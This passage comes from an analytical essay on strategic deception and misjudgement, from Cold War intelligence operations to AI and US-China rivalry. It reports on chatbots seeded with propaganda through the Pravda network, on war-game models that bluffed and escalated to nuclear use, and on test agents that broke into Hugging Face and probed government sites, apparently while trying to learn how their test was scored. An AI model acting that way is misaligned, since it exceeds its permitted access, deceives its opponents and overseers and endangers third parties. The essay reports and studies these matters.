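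The dates also do not settle whether the messages influenced the Soviet programme. The messages of 1969 to 1971 came early enough to have influenced the approval that Leitenberg places at the end of 1971, but so did the border clashes and Ovchinnikov's lobbying. Garthoff pointed to an increase in Soviet work in January 1973, about eighteen months after the messages had stopped. Soviet intelligence also never found a place in the United States where the supposed programme could have been running. Someone who took the agents' reports seriously in 1970 should have trusted them less with every year of failed searching.

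There is much better evidence that the Soviets used true American information than that they used planted information. According to the review of the 2012 history, a Soviet germ bomblet closely resembled an American design described in declassified reports. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work visible in the earlier American programme. The real reports that Washington published probably helped the Soviet germ weapons programme more than its fabricated ones did.

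### Operation Shocker

The nerve-gas deception overlapped with this one. In 1959 the FBI asked an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to play volleyball on Thursday nights at a YMCA near the White House, where a GRU officer also played. After six months the officer invited him to dinner. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered the case, told C-SPAN that the Soviets trusted Cassidy because they thought they had found him. They would have been warier of a soldier who walked into their embassy with secrets to sell.

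Cassidy spied under FBI control for 21 years and handed over some 45,000 pages of secret documents, all of which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved. Most of them had to be genuine, or the GRU would have stopped believing him. From 1962 to 1969 he worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed its nerve gases, and the Americans used him to pass on a formula for one they called GJ. It was extremely deadly but broke down too quickly to store in a weapon. Sources told Wise that the plan was for the Soviets to waste years and a good deal of money trying to make it usable.

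The obvious danger was that the Soviets might succeed, or learn something useful while failing. Soviet chemists did later develop a family of nerve agents called Novichok, which one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed after the Cold War. Wise wrote that it was ten times as strong as anything in the American arsenal. Penguin Random House's description of *Cassidy's Run* (2000) suggests that the deception "could have spurred Moscow" to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. Garthoff made a similar suggestion about chemical and biological agents at a Princeton conference in 2001, according to a newsletter that Ramsay reprinted in *Cold War Stories*.

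Neither of them showed that it happened. Proof would require Soviet laboratory records of work on GJ and evidence linking that work to Novichok, or at least a chemist who remembered such a link. Kirkus Reviews thought that Wise worked hard to make his story sound more spectacular than it was. The American records are closed as well. The Army first told Wise that it had no files on the case, then found them and kept them classified. Without those files, it is hard to know exactly what Cassidy passed on, or whether anyone in Washington checked what the Soviets did with it.

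### The programme the West missed

While some Americans were inventing a secret programme to worry the Soviets, American intelligence services knew very little about the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas rated Western intelligence on it as thin before 1972, meagre and often dubious from then until 1979, and only a little better in the 1980s. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected the laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

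The West began to understand the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors confronted Moscow on 14 May 1990, according to the National Security Archive. Leitenberg reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher.

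For nearly twenty years, many Soviet scientists heard false claims that the Americans were cheating. The West, meanwhile, mostly failed to see that the Soviet Union was cheating itself. The Soviet side had the easier task because it was hiding something, which takes no false informants. Its laboratories could pass as civilian ones, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them.

American officials made the opposite error about chemical weapons. In the late 1970s Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, expected the Soviet Union to use them in a war even if NATO did not. A senior Soviet general said after the Cold War that the weapons had been secondary, meant for retaliation. Zilinskas presents the American alarm as a success for Soviet deception. But Russia later declared 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, and a stockpile that size could have alarmed American officials without any deception.

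### Belief and response

A deceiver needs the victim to respond to the false belief in a particular way, and the four operations differed greatly in how much they required of the victim.

| Deception | Response the deceiver wanted | What happened | Evidence that the deception caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cover stories, 1941 | Stalin stays unprepared | He did | Good, though he was already inclined to wait |
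| Fortitude, 1944 | German divisions stay near Calais | Many did, for weeks | Strong for the belief, weaker for the delay |
| Reports of secret American germ weapons, 1969–71 | Unclear | The Soviet programme expanded hugely | Weak |
| The GJ formula, 1960s | The Soviets waste money on a useless gas | Unknown; they later made stronger gases | Almost none |

The wartime deceivers wanted their victims to keep doing what they were already doing, and would soon learn whether the deception had worked. In the nerve-gas case, the Americans wanted the Soviets to start something new and fail at it. They could influence what Soviet officials read, but not whether those officials would drop a bad formula, improve it, or use it to demand a bigger budget. The germ-weapons messages were a worse idea. The natural response to news of a rival's secret weapons programme is to build one's own, and it is hard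 to see what other response the senders expected.

They also had no equivalent of the decoded German signals. Without such feedback a deceiver can't tell success from failure, or notice that the victim has drawn the wrong lesson. (Someone who plants material for an AI system to read may be able to rehearse on a copy of the system, which nobody could do with Stalin.)

Magruder's principle fits all these cases, but they are a poor test of it. Deceivers who know the principle choose stories that their victims are ready to believe, so their successes will tend to confirm it even if a bolder story might also have worked. Failures are harder to find, since a victim who ignores a planted report may leave no record of having read it. The frequency of deception is also uncertain. *Military Deception in Focus* found deception in 30–53% of a random sample of 40 battles and contrasts this with earlier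 estimates of over 80%. Whaley's 82% covered only cases of strategic surprise, and neither figure measures the share of attempts that succeed.

Planted evidence is also hard to withdraw. When the Americans stopped their messages in 1971, Moscow got no sign that the earlier ones had been false, and a cheating government would have issued the same public denial as an honest one. Ken Alibek was the deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian front for much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a programme too until he toured their sites in December 1991, when what he saw convinced him they didn't. The KGB had been telling Soviet scientists for years that the American programme existed, so he may have believed in it without ever hearing of the double agents' reports.

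## Whether AI makes rivals easier or harder to read

While the KGB was telling Soviet weapons scientists about an American germ programme that no longer existed, it was also trying to build a system to warn of an American nuclear attack. The project was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It combined reports from officers abroad with a computer model of the balance of power, and it ran into problems that governments now face again as they use AI to judge their rivals.

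### The KGB's warning system

Soviet commanders of the early 1980s remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and were determined not to miss another. Officers abroad were to watch for signs that the West was preparing for war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles describes the KGB's planned list of signs, drawing on the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. The list included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials who all left a dinner at once, blood drives, the distribution of protective suits to troops, museums that closed to move their collections, large transfers to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock.

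Most of the 292 signs of war on the final list also occur in peacetime. If each had a 2% chance of appearing in any given week for an innocent reason, about six would appear in an average week, which would alarm anyone who didn't know that was normal.

The computer model was supposed to be more objective. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that the US government released in 2015, describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements that about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. The specialists who built it reportedly chose military, political and economic factors that they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. They fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. At 60 the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike, at 70 it would have a comfortable margin, and below 40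 it would be dangerously inferior. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

The number measured capability, and the KGB's analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The measure of capability may have been roughly right. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviets could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. But data about budgets and missiles could not have tested the assumption about what Washington would do with its advantage.

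The reports from abroad were flawed in a different way, because Moscow wanted one every two weeks even when there was nothing to report. According to the Advisory Board, none of the officers who worked on RYAN in the London station believed a surprise attack was close, and two of them told their chief so. They also suspected that the station was partly to blame for Moscow's fears, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy demand. According to a CIA monograph (1997), the KGB also abandoned its usual caution in collecting for RYAN and relied heavily on East German intelligence. The Americans may have made matters worse. The FBI noted that some double agents had handed over material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first.

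### The argument over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. It came at a bad moment, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard in September and the United States had invaded Grenada in October. New American missiles were also due in West Germany within weeks. The 1983 exercise added a different procedure for releasing weapons and practice in moving NATO forces through each stage of alert.

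Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years, and there is still no agreement on why.

| | Advisory Board | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| **RYAN** | Probably a major influence on leaders' fear of surprise attack, though its effect on the Politburo is unclear | A research project; a month earlier the KGB's foreign intelligence chief said the basic decisions were still to come |
| **Soviet forces** | Helicopters took nuclear weapons to combat units, and aircraft stood at 30 minutes' readiness | Limited steps in some districts, as usual during large NATO exercises |
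| **End of the alert** | By 11 November, when the exercise finished | 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use |
| **Soviet leaders** | Some seemed almost frantic about the threat of war | The Politburo's next two meetings were mostly about domestic business |

The Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." It was more cautious than some later books, acknowledging that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

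Miles traces nearly all the claims of a near-disaster to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. Gordievsky remembered urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, but nobody has found them in an archive. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Their spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, saw no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers were also listening to NATO's nuclear communications and thought they would recognise a real order.

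The East German papers are good evidence, since their writers had no later reputation to protect. Interviews with retired Soviet generals are weaker, because few would want to admit that an exercise had frightened them, and most KGB files remain closed. If the alert ended on the day the exercise went nuclear, the Soviet government probably did not fear a disguised attack, but the Advisory Board reported that Soviet aircraft stayed grounded and ready until 10 November. The National Security Archive (2018), which has published many of the documents, takes a position between the two. It finds no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch but thinks the tension of the period raised the risk of war through miscalculation.

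Miles argues persuasively that the Soviet leadership did not expect an attack that week and that RYAN could not have convinced them otherwise, though some commanders may still have been worried. The same uncertainty surrounds a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats this as a warning of what might have happened had Petrov trusted the machine. Miles points out that the General Staff accepted Petrov's word immediately, which officers expecting an attack probably would not have done.

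The board's criticism of American analysts does not depend on who is right. In 1984 the analysts had told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that statements to the contrary were propaganda. Public statements of fear are weak evidence, because a government can make them whether or not it is afraid. But the Soviets had also tried to hide many of their military preparations, and a government that only wants to look frightened has no reason to hide the evidence. The board wanted analysts to set out each plausible reading, its probability, and the damage that wrongly rejecting it could do. A 20% chance that the fear was genuine would have justified more care with exercises.

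### The hope of seeing everything

RYAN's designers had slow computers and data that clerks entered by hand. Optimists about AI think today's systems will succeed where RYAN failed. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would soon be possible to target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, traces that ambition from the 1991 Gulf War to current plans to merge satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence reports into a single picture. Several analysts he quotes expect this to expose even mobile missiles and submarines, the weapons that nuclear states count on to survive a first strike. The Pentagon has used AI in intelligence analysis since 2017, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), and American agencies say AI has influenced targeting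 in recent wars.

These examples are mostly about finding weapons. Text such as speeches, orders, purchasing notices and intercepted conversations is more promising for judging a rival's intentions, and analysts never have time to read most of it. Software could also do the dull checking that people skipped before the Iraq war. It could flag the impossible date in the forged Niger papers within a second and, with access to the files, show a reader how many reports traced back to Curveball.

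Checking sources in this way requires the agencies to give the software their sources' identities. In 2002 they withheld those identities from one another for security reasons, and a single system that held them all would be a very valuable target for a hostile intelligence service.

### Geist's case for the deceiver

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI will make rivals harder to read, the opposite of what the optimists expect. His 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons why more data will not lift the fog of war, and Lin's review explains both.

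Some of the data will be false, so an analyst needs a theory about which items to ignore. More data cannot supply that theory, because the new data may also be false, and a faster computer cannot supply it either. An observer who doubts an informant has the same problem.

Geist's other reason comes from the theory of computation. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out but also make the problem harder to compute. In a simplified case where each of 30 reports is either true or planted, there are about a billion ways to sort them. Ten more reports raise that to about a trillion.

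Lin points out that this result concerns the worst case. Ordinary situations may be far easier, and a good approximation is often enough. But approximations rest on assumptions about what the other side is likely to do, and an opponent who learns those assumptions can deliberately violate them.

Geist also thinks that AI will help the side that is hiding more than the side that is looking. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019), an article he wrote with his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal, describes systems in which one program produces fakes and another tries to spot them, so that each improves by competing with the other. A military can train such a system on complete records of its own forces, while its rival has to train a detector on whatever it has collected, some of which may already be fake. The military can also test its deceptions against its own sensors before trying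 them on its rival's.

The two researchers call the result a "fog of war machine", an automated planner of deceptions. Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists deepfakes, false signals and radar deception among its tools. Such a machine could flood the enemy's sensors with material that makes no sense to people or computers, rather than having to convince the enemy of one false story, as the Allies did before Normandy. This is closer to what Daniel and Herbig called ambiguity-increasing deception, and it is much less likely to backfire.

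Whether this would be dangerous depends on what stays hidden. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that fog could help nuclear deterrence hold, because no country could be confident of destroying all its rival's missiles at once. In peacetime, however, Geist and Blumenthal expect countries to lose the ability to gauge the military balance and to distrust even honest attempts at openness, since what a rival shows them might be a high-tech fake.

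The argument is stronger for missile launchers than for plans. A launcher can be hidden under a net among a hundred decoys, but a government that has decided on war has to tell many of its own people, and a rival can steal any order it writes. American agencies worked out Russia's intentions towards Ukraine from specific intelligence about its plans, after troop counts had failed to settle the question. Decoys and false signals would not have protected those plans, though a mass of convincing false plans might have.

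### Fabricated media and seeded chatbots

In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, a video seemed to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Bellingcat (2025), a group that investigates using publicly available material, showed in *India-Pakistan Conflict* that someone had put false words over footage of a 2024 press conference. By then the clip had around 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets had reported it as genuine.

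The forgery was crude enough for outsiders to expose quickly, which supports the optimists, but it still reached a large audience during the fighting. There is no public evidence that either government changed its military plans because of it. Both could track aircraft losses through radar, pilots and intercepted signals, so a fake video was unlikely to fool a general staff. It could have more effect on a prime minister whose voters believe the enemy has just admitted defeat and ask why the army is stopping.

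Planting material for machines to find is a newer method. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, examined the Pravda network. The network's roughly 150 websites republish Russian propaganda in many languages but have few human readers, and NewsGuard argued that their purpose was to get their claims into AI chatbots' answers. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

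Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much less disinformation. In their small test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references tended to appear in answers about topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources existed when reliable ones were scarce, and they saw little evidence of successful manipulation.

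The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was spreading, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true, so its figure shows how chatbots perform under unfavourable conditions and is a bad estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet propaganda. But intelligence analysts ask about obscure factories, minor officials and remote bases, where ten planted articles might be all there is to find. A chatbot that draws on all ten can easily make a single source look like ten. The American agencies' threat assessment for 2026 gave AI more space than ever but, as Defense One noted, contained nothing meaningful about disinformation.

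### How much people trust the machine

Bad advice from a machine does harm only if someone follows it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for errors, makes that more likely. Horowitz expects this bias to be worst when a technology is new and people think it performs better than it does. Later, people can ignore a system that has become better than they think, which he calls a "trust gap".

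In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. If intelligence services follow the same pattern, analysts will be at risk of trusting AI too much after a little training.

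The participants were members of the public, so the experiment can't show how professionals would behave after years with the same system. Horowitz says that researchers lack the evidence to measure how AI will affect nuclear stability. The KGB is a partial exception to his pattern. Some of its officers abroad grew more sceptical of RYAN as the demands for reports went on, and East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, called it a "burdensome waste of time". The KGB officers sent in their reports anyway because Moscow wanted them, and an analyst could likewise pass on a machine's conclusions without believing them.

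Horowitz adds that governments will take more risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. The Soviet Union had that doubt in 1983. The governments most tempted to let AI take over attack warning may therefore have the least time to check its reports.

### Language models as rival states

Language models can also play the rival in exercises that let officials practise for a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no obvious warning. Peaceful moves were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attack. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer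 models and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, gave the models more room to bluff. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the position and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced a move and separately chose its actual move, so Payne could compare the two.

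At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out attacks on cities were rare. No model chose to surrender or make a real concession. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis grew serious. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline, so an opponent that relied on its earlier record would have badly misjudged it.

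These numbers don't predict what a government would do with an AI adviser. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced the ones Payne used. The models faced no real losses, and a game that opens with a nuclear crisis and a menu of nuclear options may encourage players to use them. Payne's results are more useful as a caution about war games played by AI. When a model plays China, its moves are evidence about the model. If officials treat those moves as insight into Beijing, they have added a source that sounds confident but has no information about Beijing's secret plans.

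In 86% of the games, at least one action went further than the model had intended, and the opponent saw only the action.

### Actions that nobody decided on

Something similar has now happened outside a game. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that the likely culprits were its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had been testing their hacking skills. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

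Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Both companies are based in the United States, and the affair did not become a dispute between governments, but a similar incident involving two countries could. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, officials in Washington would have seen hundreds of coordinated attempts to get into government systems, all from China.

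Until recently, a large, coordinated break-in was fairly good evidence that someone in charge had decided on it, because it took many skilled people working to a plan. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival state has ordered an attack on it this month, and then detects such a break-in. If half of such orders lead to a break-in like this, and one happens without an order in only one month in a hundred, the estimate should rise to 85%. If stray AI agents raise that rate to one month in ten, the estimate should rise only to 36%. Officials who trained before AI agents existed will tend to assume the lower rate.

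Governments will be inclined to see a plan behind whatever a rival does. Berlin and Washington each made that mistake over Samoa in the 1880s, when their representatives there were acting without orders. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay on relations with the United States, the Chinese scholar Xiao warns that where trust is low, governments may mistake a malfunction for a coordinated attack, or an unintended output for a signal. She adds that because AI systems act so fast, governments will have less time to work out what happened.

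Real attackers can now exploit the confusion by blaming an experiment that got out of hand. A victim will miss some deliberate attacks if it accepts this excuse too readily, and will retaliate for accidents if it never accepts it.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, under which governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Xiao also wants a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A quick message helps only if the sender knows what happened. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents. A government that asked the company on 16 July could have passed on an honest denial and then had to withdraw it on 20 July, which would have made the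 government's next denial harder to believe. Anthropic, another American AI company, disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests that went back to April.

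## Whether the United States and China misread each other's AI aims

How Washington would interpret a stray Chinese AI agent, or Beijing an American one, depends largely on what each already thinks the other wants from AI. Many American officials and company heads believe that China is racing them to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work people do, and then superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Some think the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to impose its will on all others. Some specialists, however, think that China mainly wants to use AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices, and that Americans are attributing their own ambition to China.

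Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead American official on relations with China, is among the powerful people who believe the two countries are in an AI race. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his view in June. In September he told an audience in Washington that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*.

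### The case that Beijing means to overtake the United States

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by that year.

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, starts from the nature of the Communist Party rather than from any one plan. The party tolerates no independent centre of power, and it treats sovereignty, security and development as interests it can't bargain over. AI is useful for all three because it lets the state watch 1.4 billion people, could speed up the army's decisions in a war over Taiwan, and promises growth that doesn't depend on American technology. A 2017 law obliges every organisation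 and citizen to help the intelligence services. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the army is supposed to benefit from whatever commercial laboratories discover. Remler concedes that practical friction slows this, but he thinks no Chinese company could refuse a request from the party. The latest Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy.

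In an article of 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and says he wants the state to mobilise resources across the country for a "systemic leap" in its abilities (English version in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte* quotes another passage, in which Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will take the initiative on the battlefield.

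A government with such aims would also have reason to hide its progress, since Washington would probably tighten its controls on chip exports if China seemed about to catch up. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme behind civilian laboratories, and military-civil fusion could offer similar cover. But training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to conceal than the fermenters used to make germ weapons. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, along with technical reports on how they built them. If the state were hiding its progress, it would have to be holding back something better than these models, and no such project is publicly known.

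American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of training their models on the outputs of American ones, through networks of accounts that disguise who is using them. If the accusation is right, the laboratories are hiding a weakness, because they depend on American work more than they admit and Chinese progress is less independent than it looks.

### The case that China mainly wants AI in use

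Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology that will make many industries and services more productive, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). In a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

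The main Chinese document is the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which sets targets of more than 70% adoption of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Cowhig lists its six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Superintelligence isn't one of them, but the science section includes automated research and development, which some American developers expect to be the route to superintelligence. China could therefore move closer to superintelligence by following the plan.

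Chinese companies' behavior also fits the plan fairly well. They put much of their effort into making models cheap to run, and they give many of them away, so developers around the world have adopted them. One firm, Unitree, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robots and other machines that use AI are a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the podcast, said Americans look for benchmarks while the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor".

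Edelman didn't mean this as reassurance, because he thinks a country gains power from AI by spreading it through its economy. He thinks the United States learned this when it found itself relying on foreign equipment for 5G mobile networks. He also said that the idea of a race is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy, where politicians often use it to justify what they already wanted to do.

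Some support for the charge that Americans are projecting their own aims onto China comes from people who want the United States to win. The leading American developers were founded to build AGI, so their staff ask how close a rival is to building it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme to beat China. He warned that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies he thought it hadn't yet.

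Remler and Chan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both cite the 2017 plan and AI Plus. Remler sees them as parts of a strategy for power and Chan sees them as efforts to put AI to use, but a country can gain power by putting AI to use. Remler himself complains that talk of a race distracts from what Chinese systems can already do. Chan says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and he compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project.

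The dispute therefore conflates two claims about China's aims. There is good evidence that Beijing wants to match or surpass the United States in AI, but much less that it is trying to build superintelligence first. American policies based on fear of a decisive strategic advantage depend on the second claim.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Much of the evidence would look similar whichever aim Beijing had.

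| Evidence | If Beijing is racing to superintelligence | If it mainly wants AI in use | How much it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Goals of world leadership; the real project may be secret | Goals of world leadership, with targets for adoption | Some |
| Budgets | A few enormous training projects | Money spread over industry, robots and services | Little while chips are scarce |
| Computing capacity | Every chip it can get, from any country | Enough for users, with a preference for home-made chips | Potentially a lot |
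| Speeches | Rivalry, self-reliance and calls for cooperation | The same | Almost nothing |
| Private statements | Orders to get there first | Questions about output, jobs and political control | Most, but little is public |

Plans are better evidence than speeches because Chinese officials act on them. A ministry or provincial government that takes AI Plus seriously will spend money on adoption, so publishing a false plan would misdirect China's own economy. But Beijing could still have a secret project alongside the public one, and its goal of leadership by 2030 doesn't show what it means by leadership.

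Budgets are weaker evidence for Chan's view than they first seem. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. When Chan testified, the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year. But Chan attributes China's different approach partly to shortages of chips and capital, and a government that badly wanted superintelligence would face the same shortages.

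The export controls that slow China down also make it harder to learn what it would do without them. Suppose an American analyst thinks it 50% likely that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. If China could buy any chips it liked, she might expect spending on the American scale 90% of the time from a racing government and 20% of the time from one that mainly wanted adoption. If she saw no such spending, her estimate would fall to 11%. With export controls in force, she might expect such spending only 15% of the time from a racing government and 5% of the time from one that mainly wanted adoption, so its absence should lower her estimate only to 47%.

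The chip shortage could also be shaping Beijing's intentions. Chinese leaders may have no plan to build superintelligence with the chips they have, but might form one if they had more. An American who correctly judged their present plans could still be wrong about what they would do in 2029.

China's effort to make its own chips is also weak evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, because a country that wanted to run AI in every factory without depending on a hostile supplier would need those chips too. Beijing had already set out in 2014 to lead in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chan says that the American restrictions on Huawei, and then the wider controls of 2022 and 2023, shocked the Chinese government and greatly accelerated the work.

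The chips that China declines to buy reveal more about its aims. The United States allows some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor though not the newest. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November 2026 Bessent attributed a "paucity" of Chinese orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips. If Beijing expected whoever reached superintelligence in the next year or two to gain lasting power, it would probably buy every H200 on offer. It appears to value its own chip industry more than a faster start in AI.

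Even the low orders have other explanations. Chinese companies have been able to use American chips in data centres abroad, so they may have had less need to import them. A government that expected the contest to last ten years might also accept a slow start in return for a secure supply. The low orders are therefore evidence against a sprint, but they don't rule out a slower attempt to overtake the United States.

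Official statements can support almost any view of China's AI aims. Chen's article uses the language of great-power rivalry and also calls for "an application-oriented approach". It appeared in a journal run by China's internet regulator, so it is better evidence than remarks for foreign guests. But Chen is a security minister, and when he describes AI as a threat to party rule, he is also arguing for a bigger role for his ministry.

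Private statements could reveal much more about a rival's AI aims, as specific intelligence revealed Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine. American agencies may have such intelligence on Chinese AI, but the public doesn't. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials argue official talks can help by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The talks are less likely to reveal a plan that Beijing wants to keep secret, because Beijing chooses what its delegates say.

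### Party leaders and company founders

The clearest Chinese statement of interest in something like superintelligence comes from a company, the AI developer Z.AI. In July 2026 Tang Jie, one of its co-founders, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to work out how AI makes its decisions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Mint (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, also talk about achieving AGI.

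Founders have reasons to talk this way whether or not they expect to succeed, since ambitious goals attract staff and investors. Tang's words also don't show that the party shares his aim. Chan thinks AGI is mostly not the overriding goal even among founders. But the difference between a company's aims and the leadership's may not last. If Remler is right that no company can refuse the party, Beijing could take over a successful project it had never ordered.

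Chinese leaders can also change their priorities quickly. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.AI said it had. An American who had read only AI Plus would not have predicted Beijing's reaction, but the reaction isn't evidence of a race to superintelligence. Beijing was responding to a particular threat to its computer networks, and would have wanted to counter it whether it was pursuing AI Plus or superintelligence.

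China's internet regulator warned in its 2025 safety framework that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that AI must always stay under human control. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, points out that Chen, by contrast, doesn't mention human extinction in his essay and worries most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability.

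Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Communist Party's control. A party that fears losing control has good reason to distrust a machine that rewrites itself, but also to avoid letting a foreign rival be the only one to own it.

Observers in Beijing likewise have to distinguish the aims of American companies from those of the US government. The companies set out to build AGI, while the government has often used the race to explain its support for more energy production and less regulation. Chinese officials who read a founder's essay as government policy would repeat the mistake Berlin and Washington made over Samoa.

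### Who gains from the race story

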